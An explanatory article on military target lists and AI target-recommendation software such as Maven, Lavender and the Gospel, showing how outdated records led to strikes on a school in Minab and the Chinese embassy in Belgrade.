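# AI target selection and outdated map data: how civilian sites are mistaken for military targets

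## How a place becomes a military target on a list

Armed forces choose many of their targets from lists that intelligence and planning staff prepare in advance. Each entry records a location and what is there, and either can be wrong. If the description is wrong, a missile can hit its exact coordinates and still destroy the wrong kind of building. In 1999 an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times (2026) mentioned that error when it reported preliminary findings that outdated data had led the US military to strike a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

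Software now helps build and order target lists. A target-recommendation system finds, scores or ranks possible targets for people to approve, and does not itself release a weapon. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a given region, was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven works inside an older procedure of records, reviews and approvals, and a wrong description can pass through that procedure with or without software.

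### One building, from photograph to candidate

The fullest public account of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 but did not publish it. Some details have probably changed, since the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced that the Air Force's own targeting publication had incorporated updates from the joint text, including 50 revised definitions. The basic idea seems to have survived, as the Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026) still defined targeting in June as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them.

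The 2018 procedure has six phases, which can overlap: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of weapons and other means, the commander's decision, the mission, and an assessment afterwards. Most of the work of identifying a building happens during target development.

Suppose analysts correctly recorded a two-storey building at the edge of a naval base as a naval storehouse some years ago. The navy has since moved out and a school has moved in, but the entry still lists the building as a storehouse. This outdated record produces a misclassification, a wrong statement of what a place is, even though the coordinates are exact.

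The building first enters the system through intelligence collection. The intelligence staff of the joint force (the combined force under one commander) sets the priorities, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies and examines satellite images. An image can establish the building's position, size and shape, but its function is harder to determine, and the label "storehouse" was an inference from the start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that functional characteristics "are often difficult to discern". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition since replaced, explained that analysts usually cannot observe function directly and that reaching a plausible conclusion can require considerable speculation.

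To record the inference, analysts open an electronic folder for the building and file intelligence, planning and legal information in it. The building's target record is a database entry that gives its location and function, along with the date and source of the intelligence. Staffs build strike lists from the target database, the official collection of these records. According to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database in the United States, while various military agencies and commands maintain the intelligence behind each entry's "basic encyclopedia" number. The DIA therefore shares responsibility for keeping entries current. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times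 investigation.

Target developers next work out why the building matters. Under the doctrine, a target's importance depends on its relationship to the other parts of a system, which here would be the navy's supply network. The developers estimate how soon the loss would affect the navy, how long the navy would need to recover, and what reserves it has. This work can be careful, but it assumes the building is a storehouse. Once the folder meets the required standard, the building moves from a list of nominated places to a list of candidate targets.

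### Vetting and validation

A candidate target can go through two reviews before it is approved. Vetting checks that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current, including whether a building labeled "storehouse" is in fact one. Validation checks that the target serves the commander's aims and that the law permits an attack on it.

Vetting is also optional. Under the 2018 doctrine, the joint force commander decides whether to start it, and intelligence agencies then help with the analysis. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA, the National Security Agency, the DIA and the NGA among them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts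 away from the doubtful cases. An agency's doubts are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, but they do not limit the commander's authority to attack.

The argument from capacity is fair but incomplete, because a commander has to suspect that a label is wrong before ordering the check that would find the error. A storehouse beside a naval base, with a full target folder and exact coordinates, gives the commander little reason to suspect one.

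The public texts do not show how often commanders skip vetting, and they do not quite agree on whether it is required. The same 2018 publication that makes vetting optional also describes validation as a step for candidates "once vetted". According to Popular Science's account of a Pentagon targeting manual, a target must pass vetting before the agencies approve it. Practice may well be stricter than the doctrine requires. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but that it remained unclear whether anyone had started formal vetting before the strikes on Iran. The Pentagon has long known the risks, and *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlights a warning, in bold type in the military's manual on target development,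 that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions".

A target validation board or a similar body validates each candidate target, and the joint force commander bears final responsibility. The board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how a force may use its weapons. The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises the board. CBS News has reported that in deliberate strikes, military lawyers review the compiled intelligence throughout the process. The legal question is whether the place is a military objective, roughly an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage, though a lawyer can also ask how old the intelligence is. If outdated intelligence lists a school as a naval storehouse, the board can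 correctly decide that the storehouse would be a military objective and so approve an attack on the school.

### From strike list to damage assessment

The air, land, sea and other components of the force nominate validated targets for a set period, such as the period covered by a single air tasking order. The air component normally merges these nominations into one draft list, ranked by priority, and draws a cut line where it expects aircraft and weapons to run out. A target's position relative to the line doesn't guarantee whether it will be attacked. The joint force commander or a delegate approves the list. This is what people usually mean by a strike list, and its official name is the joint integrated prioritized target list.

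Specialists match a weapon to the building, and a certified analyst measures the aimpoint in three dimensions. Trained staff also estimate collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to people and objects that are not lawful targets. If a school has been mislabeled as a storehouse, these staff will look for civilians in the streets around it and have no reason to look for pupils inside. After the attack, assessment staff judge whether it had the intended effect and whether the force needs to strike again. They could record the building as a destroyed storehouse before anyone learns that it was a school.

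Many people handle a target entry, and each may assume that someone earlier checked it. The New York Times reports that before the Belgrade strike, military planners assumed the intelligence agency had verified the site. Under current US practice, officers at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, must also check the data they receive from the DIA. When that data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with NGA imagery, but the newspaper reports that this sometimes does not happen in the opening days of a war.

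### Planned targets and newly found ones

US doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about and can prepare for, from dynamic targeting, for those that come up too late for the current plan. Deliberate planning of daily air sorties follows a 72-hour timeline, according to *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dynamic targeting usually happens within the current 24-hour period. The two differ in timing, and the U.S. Air Force called it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

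Stored records matter far more for planned targets. A drone crew that spots a missile launcher on a road works largely from what its sensors show at that moment. The danger is that the crew will act too hastily, and the doctrine allows staff to describe such a target in less detail before they attack it. Planners who schedule a strike on the storehouse have more time to check, but they may never have watched the place, and its file already identifies it as a target. Planners rely on these files most when a campaign opens with a large first wave of strikes. The Independent reported that officials spent several years developing possible targets before the 2026 war with Iran and added hundreds of new locations in the last weeks before it began.

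The two categories also overlap. Some targets are already on an approved list but are not in the day's plan, and a change in priority or access can bring one forward at short notice. If this happens with the storehouse, the staff inherits an old description and has perhaps a few hours to question it.

### Target lists and the no-strike list

A validated target goes on one of two lists. The joint target list holds targets with no special restrictions. The restricted target list holds targets with conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult another agency first. Mobile-phone towers are one of the doctrine's examples of restricted targets, because friendly forces may also need the network.

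The no-strike list names places protected by international law or the rules of engagement, including schools, hospitals, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. Forces may not attack these places without special review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the list as "not a target list", though critical to the targeting process, and expect staff to update it continuously.

The wrong label "naval storehouse" makes the school eligible for the joint target list and gives nobody a reason to enter it on the no-strike list, so a planner who compares the lists finds no conflict. If both lists draw on the same record, they amount to one safeguard. The comparison can catch the error only if whoever maintains the no-strike list learned about the school from another source.

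Taking a building off a target list can be difficult. The doctrine calls for procedures that make additions and deletions responsive and verifiable, but it also includes a warning to commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective. The warning is sensible if the building really is a storehouse, but it also means that an officer with a vague doubt about one entry has to argue against it to get the entry removed.

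### Recommendation systems and autonomous weapons

Target-recommendation systems differ from autonomous weapons, though public debate often conflates them. A recommendation system only produces a list or a suggestion. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

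Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, a class that includes remotely operated armed drones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). It bans no particular weapon, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters when the current version came out. Its best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site. Software that only ranks buildings for an officer to approve does not engage targets, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone crew could therefore comply fully with the directive and still attack a school listed as a storehouse.

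The latest public version of the directive appears to be the one dated 25 January 2023. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. Whether a new version should cover recommendation software is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and concedes that this would need a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

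Software is taking on more of the targeting process. Under the unpublished doctrine of April 2026, Amoussou reports, AI would start some steps under human supervision, whereas the earlier rules had a person start each one. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", The Independent reported. These assurances concern the last step. In an earlier step, called pre-selection, software narrows and ranks the possible targets. A person who approves entries from that list is therefore choosing among places the software has already put forward, labelled as their records describe them.

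## How software scores and ranks possible targets

Software narrows and orders a target list in several steps, only some of which involve AI. It combines data feeds, detects and labels objects, links them to stored records, scores and ranks them, and may suggest a weapon for each. The school's incorrect listing as a naval storehouse comes from the stored records, so the error is present before scoring starts.

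The Pentagon has not published Maven's scoring method. Public knowledge of it comes from demonstrations, officials' remarks, Palantir documents and journalism, above all the work of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. She published a book in 2026 on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software. This evidence covers the input data and what users see on the screen fairly well, but includes much less about the calculations in between.

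### Combining feeds and labelling objects

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and documents, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which takes the figure from Manson's book. Many of the sources had incompatible formats, and analysts used to move between separate terminals and even paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led the project in its early years, said people once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Combining the feeds means giving observations a common map and clock, so that a radar return and a drone image of the same truck show up as one object.

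A computer vision model then identifies objects in the images by comparing them with patterns it learned from labelled examples. Early versions did this poorly. In Somalia, the first models processed each frame of drone video separately, so labels flickered on and off when a model detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software, Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. They started using it again after a specialist helped them adjust it, and in one live operation it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

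A label can also be correct but too coarse to be useful. Microsoft, one of the companies that built models for the project, at one point cut the categories down to people and vehicles because finer distinctions could depend on as few as three pixels. The label "person" does not distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or an adult from a child. Manson, who described the episode in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, cautioned that it does not represent today's models.

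Maven displays the results on a map. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels. A school recorded as a storehouse would not get a blue outline.

### Detected targets and inherited targets

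The next step links sensor data to the military's existing records. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven as cross-referencing public information with classified databases, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's. Entries with very different origins can therefore appear side by side on the same screen.

Some possible targets are detected targets, which the software found in recent sensor data, typically something like a missile launcher on a truck. The model may have mistaken a crane for a launcher, but the image is new. Others, including the storehouse, are inherited targets, which people entered in the target database earlier and which the software imports with their labels attached.

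Fixed targets mostly come from existing lists. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, while the United States has compiled its lists of fixed Iranian sites over decades. According to a Washington Post story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, Maven suggested targets during the planning for Iran, issued precise coordinates and prioritised the targets by importance. The two accounts are compatible, because software can "suggest" a place that it merely copied from a database. The word therefore doesn't show who first decided that a place was military, which is in dispute for the Minab school.

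An attack can also hit the wrong people when the software has identified the object correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly labelled the object as a vehicle, but a vehicle detector does not assess whether the people inside are a threat.

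### What a confidence score measures

A confidence score expresses how strongly a system's inputs support its label for an object. Image models commonly produce one by first giving each possible label a raw number and then converting those numbers into shares that add up to 1. The usual conversion, called softmax, is:

share of label *i* = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here z is the raw number for a label and e is about 2.718. If a model gives a building 4 for "storehouse", 1 for "school" and 0 for "house", the shares are about 94%, 5% and 2%. Many image classifiers use this formula, but it is not public whether Maven does.

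The model divides 100% among only the labels its designers included. If they leave out the correct label, "school", the same raw numbers give "storehouse" about 98%, so the model becomes more confident in the wrong label.

Developers can test whether a model's scores are reliable by collecting, say, 1,000 objects that it scored at 90% and counting how many of the labels were right. If about 900 were, the scores are well calibrated, at least for images like those in the test. In different conditions, accuracy can fall sharply while the scores stay high. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground.

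Old information creates a different problem, because the software calculates the score without checking whether its inputs are still accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence in the storehouse's folder supports the label at 95%, and that there is a 60% chance the building's use has not changed since someone gathered that evidence. The chance that the building is a storehouse today is then roughly 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, ignoring the small chance that a wrong label has since become right. The 95% shown on the screen does not account for the chance that the building's use has changed. A new satellite image may not help, since a school can occupy a former storehouse without changing the roof.

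Repetition can inflate a score too. For example, a building might at first seem equally likely to be a storehouse or something else. Three reports then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if the building is a storehouse. If the reports are independent, the odds that it is a storehouse rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. But if two of the reports copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. A system that combines well over a hundred feeds needs some way of tracing which of them share an origin, or it can count a single old record as several independent reports.

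### A toy ranking of three sites

One simple way for software to rank targets is to score each site from 0 to 100 on military value, confidence and urgency (how soon the chance to strike it will pass), then take a weighted total. The numbers below are invented, including the weights of 50% for value, 30% for confidence and 20% for urgency. Maven's real method may be quite different.

| Site | Where the label comes from | Value | Confidence | Urgency | Total |
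|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher on a truck | Detected in today's drone video | 90 | 60 | 90 | 81.0 |
| Naval storehouse | Inherited from the target database | 80 | 95 | 40 | 76.5 |
| Coastal radar | Detected in this week's intercepted signals | 70 | 80 | 60 | 71.0 |

The launcher ranks first because it is valuable and may soon drive away, even though its label is the least certain of the three. The storehouse's high confidence score puts it second, ahead of the radar. If the force has two missiles available, it will fire them at the launcher and the storehouse.

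Correcting one inherited label from "naval storehouse" to "primary school" reduces the building's value and urgency scores to 0 and its total to 28.5. The radar then moves up to second place and becomes the target of the second missile. The building, its coordinates and the sensor data are unchanged.

The school still has 28.5 points when it should have none. A weighted sum adds points for confidence in any label, and the system is now very confident that the building is a school. Multiplying the three scores would bring the total to 0. A better design would remove protected places before ranking. Both fixes require the correct label, so neither would have helped while the record still listed the building as a storehouse.

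An allowance for age would have lowered the storehouse's rank even without the correct label. If the designers replace its 95 with the 57 from the earlier calculation, its total drops to 65.1 and it falls behind the radar. Ranking an unchecked old entry below a site with fresh evidence would have given an analyst a reason to look again, although the software still would not have detected the school. Choosing the discount is hard because someone has to estimate how often buildings of that kind change use.

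People also set the weights, based on their judgement of military priorities. A commander who wants to destroy mobile launchers before they fire will give urgency more weight, which will put more uncertain detections near the top of the list. Someone who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether a site ranks high because it is important, because its label is well supported, or because time is short.

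### From a ranked target to a weapon

The best-documented ranking in Maven is of weapons rather than targets. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target and the software compares nearby aircraft and other forces by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS describes a recommendation algorithm that proposes and ranks these options. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

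Evidence for the ranking of targets themselves is weaker and comes mainly from the Washington Post's anonymous sources and Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Klare writes that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Neither account explains how importance is determined. The software might calculate it, or it might sort targets by priorities that the commander's staff entered earlier. The second method is much less automated, but both could produce lists that look identical.

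Maven has taken over some steps that people used to perform. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed much of it in exercises in which soldiers found targets, filtered out those they could not lawfully attack, set priorities and assigned weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Manson told Hendrix that the developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a person was involved. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. When this was reported in 2023 and 2024, a person still made the final decision to strike.

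The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Did Claude propose targets?

Large language models, which generate and interpret text, were a late addition to Maven. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Accounts differ on what part Claude played in the Iran campaign.

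The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Noon Post (2026), citing the Washington Post, says Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. The Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer says more narrowly that Maven suggested the targets and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign.

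Other accounts give Claude a supporting role. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets but helped synchronise Maven's other modules and models, rather like a sophisticated interface. It adds that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any large language model. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that language models were not finding targets through computer vision but were speeding up the processes around a decision.

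Central Command calls what its AI generates "points of interest" rather than "targets". Its spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that these points help analysts and that the tools do not make targeting decisions. Hawkins declined to name the tools, so his statement covers Central Command's AI in general and does not show what Claude did.

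When the United States began passing the locations of Russian equipment to Ukraine in 2022, it called them "points of interest" because it did not want to become a direct participant in the war. Manson told Democracy Now! that the term covered everything short of a target. In one case, Ukrainian forces received the location of what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher and hit it 18 minutes later. A point of interest can therefore have the same location and label as a target, and differ only in that nobody with authority has yet approved an attack. On this reading, Hawkins's statement is consistent with reports that software proposed places to strike.

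Which component proposed the target remains in dispute. A language model could shape a target list without detecting anything itself. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and identify patterns over time. CSIS also describes Palantir tools that let users ask questions about uploaded documents and build assistants for particular tasks. If an analyst asks such an assistant for naval storehouses near a port, and the database lists the school as one, an answer that accurately reflects the database will include the school. If the assistant summarises the building's folder but leaves out the date of the intelligence, the analyst won't see the detail most likely to raise doubt.

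The evidence suggests that Claude helped people search, summarise and organise the material behind target lists. No public account shows it detecting objects in images. Reports that it helped identify targets may refer to this supporting work or to something more direct, and the Pentagon has not released the records that would show which. In either case, language models seem to have greatly increased the number of targets Maven could handle. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that they raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

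Claude no longer runs in Maven. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out early in 2026 because the company refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing a BBC report of 5 October, says that the Pentagon had by then stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. In his published remarks, Michael does not say what the replacement models may propose.

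### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures are from 2024 and may no longer hold. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures come from a Bloomberg report on tank recognition, which put the software's rate below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. The training images came largely from deserts, which probably explains part of the drop.

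The military was already using the software in combat. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said afterwards that machine learning had helped to identify them. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, says this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged such use in individual strikes. Moore said the purpose was to find "where there might be threats", a modest claim that is probably right for a detector of that quality.

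If the 60% figure means that the software finds 60 out of 100 tanks, it also leaves out how often the software labels something else a tank. In an area with 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles, a detector that finds 60% of the tanks and mislabels just 1% of the other vehicles as tanks would report 60 real tanks and 99 false ones, so most of its reports would be wrong. With fewer tanks in the area, the share of false reports would be higher. Analysts can weed out the false reports if they have time.

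The published accuracy figures don't form a trend either. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80% a week after the first combat trials began. That is higher than the 2024 figure, but the two aren't comparable because the earlier test covered people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. Accuracy also depends on conditions. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne's exercises noticed a model getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

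Newer evidence is mostly qualitative. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but the assessment it refers to measured a whole targeting team's output, not the accuracy of labels. Manson told Bateman that attempts to put target recognition on drones had not succeeded, while in a 2025 demonstration the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Computer vision has advanced so fast that 60% is probably wrong as a figure for Maven's current accuracy, but no comparable percentage for the 2026 models appears to be public.

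Accuracy in tests also does not necessarily mean less harm in war. Shabibi examined Maven's early use in Somalia, where it was introduced in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose afterward. The finding is a fair reason to question officials' promises of greater precision, but it is weaker evidence that Maven caused the rise, because Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and the military has not disclosed which strikes the software assisted.

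These percentages all measure how well a model identifies objects visible in an image, so they are irrelevant to the storehouse. Even a detector that recognised every tank in all weather would not change the label the building had inherited.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to propose buildings and other structures to attack, and another called Lavender to score individuals. Much of what is publicly known about these systems comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call in 2023 and 2024.

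The main figure for the Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 in a single day, half of which were attacked. This count doesn't measure how many proposals were correct, and it depends on what qualifies as a target. Noon Post writes that the Gospel widened the definition to include "power targets" such as residential towers, universities, banks and public buildings. The software may have found such places faster, but officers would have had to decide that they belonged on the list.

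Lavender worked more like the toy ranking, but it scored people instead of sites. Abraham's sources said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people as likely militants. The officers said the army approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the label right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, around 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The total also depended on where commanders set the threshold, since lowering it adds people about whom the evidence is weaker.

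A person's record can go out of date much faster than a building's. Officers told Abraham that a man marked as a target might give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and that the army could then track and bomb the new holder. The link between a name and a phone number, like the label "storehouse", was inherited from earlier records.

The Israeli military disputed this account in April 2024, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It has described the Gospel as a tool that recommends targets to an intelligence researcher, who then makes a separate identification. The two sides agree that software organised information about possible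 targets and that officers gave the approval. They disagree on whether Lavender's output was a prediction and on how much independent checking followed. The military has not published the ratings or the sample behind the 90% figure, so outsiders cannot test either version.

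## How a record about a building goes out of date

A target record attaches a description to a place, and these records can be wrong in four ways. The position can be wrong, with coordinates that lead to a different building. The function can be wrong, as when a database lists a school as a storehouse. An object can be missing, which matters most for protected places, because a no-strike list can't protect a hospital that isn't on it. Finally, a record can be outdated, meaning that its information was once right but no longer is.

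All four errors contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999. The director of the CIA and the deputy secretary of defense explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July, in Tenet (1999), *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, and Hamre (1999), *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*. American planners wanted to hit the headquarters of Yugoslavia's Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an arms agency. They had its position wrong by about 300 metres and mistook the embassy, which stood at their coordinates, for the headquarters. US databases did not list the embassy at its new address and still placed it at an old one, about four miles away, that had been correct until 1996.

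The mistake here can be described as a wrong position for the arms agency or a wrong function for the building. It could have been corrected by moving the agency's point on the map or by changing the building's label. More precise measurement helps only when the position is wrong, so it would not help with the storehouse that has become a school, whose coordinates are already exact.

The other two errors also tend to occur together. When an institution moves, the record of its old site becomes outdated, and no record shows it at its new site. If a school moves into a former storehouse, for example, the target list still describes the building as a storehouse, and the no-strike list does not include it.

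### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In March 1999, US intelligence officers began considering the arms agency's headquarters as a target for NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. They had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but an air strike needs coordinates. In mid-April, an intelligence officer tried to find the address on two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of the maps marked the agency's building or showed the embassy at its 1999 location.

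The officer resorted to intersection and resection, which the US military teaches for finding distant points on the ground. Intersection locates a distant object by drawing lines towards it from two known positions, and resection locates the observer from known landmarks. Both give only an approximate location, and Tenet testified that they were unsuitable for aerial targeting. On a city street, an approximate location can easily be the wrong building, and in this case it was the embassy.

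Staff then checked several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools or places of worship near the coordinates. Every database that included the Chinese embassy listed it at the old site, so the search found no problem. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building. Yet American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address. The address was incidental to that report, and nobody copied it into a database. Some CIA and Pentagon employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them, because nobody was looking for an embassy.

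Officials reviewed the proposed target in three meetings at the CIA without discussing how the officer had located it. The file therefore went forward without a warning, and reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. In their database review, they compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered in the database. Tenet called this process circular. The two sets would have matched even if the building was the wrong one.

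Senior officers asked whether the agency was a legitimate target and how much unintended damage a strike might cause. According to Hamre, they did not normally question how analysts had located a target. He said they would have in this case if the folder had named the method.

One officer doubted that the location was right. Targeting was not part of his usual job, but he heard about the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information, a few years earlier, that put the headquarters a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support his recollection. He left for two days of training without passing it on, and he did not yet know that the building was on the strike list.

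When he returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he learned that the attack was due that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, and another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but the officers in Europe recalled being told that it might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the agency. The strike followed shortly afterwards, and no senior manager with the power to stop it had heard of the problem.

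Officials judged those calls differently. The New York Times reported in 1999 that the CIA's inspector general had found that the officer's concerns went unheeded. The committee's chairman, Porter Goss, said after his staff had interviewed both sides that it looked like simple miscommunication. Either way, the missing embassy record weakened the warning, because the officer could say only that the planners might have picked the wrong building. If any database had placed the embassy there, he could have warned that the target might be an embassy, which is a much stronger reason to recall a bomber.

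There is some evidence that the embassy strike was a freak accident. The CIA did not usually assemble target files on its own and had no written procedure for doing so, and The Independent reported in 1999 that the embassy was the only target the agency nominated during the war. Hamre told the committee that, of more than 900 targets struck, this was the only one that staff had misidentified during target development. But the Pentagon had counted 30 cases of unintended damage and had not yet settled the cause of 14 of them. A misidentified embassy is also more likely to come to light than a misidentified office block, since a strike on an office block that was empty at night could have been recorded as a success.

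The weakness in the databases affected more than one building. Tenet said that the databases existed to catalogue targets, not non-targets, and that keeping them current for cities around the world was impossible. Hamre concluded that the no-strike system was inadequate because it relied on databases that nobody updated well enough.

This account comes from the institutions that made the mistake, but it reflects poorly on them, and committee staff also examined the original targeting documents. The US government had already given its explanation to the Chinese government on 17 June, in a presentation later released as Pickering (1999), *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. Many Chinese officials continued to suspect a deliberate attack.

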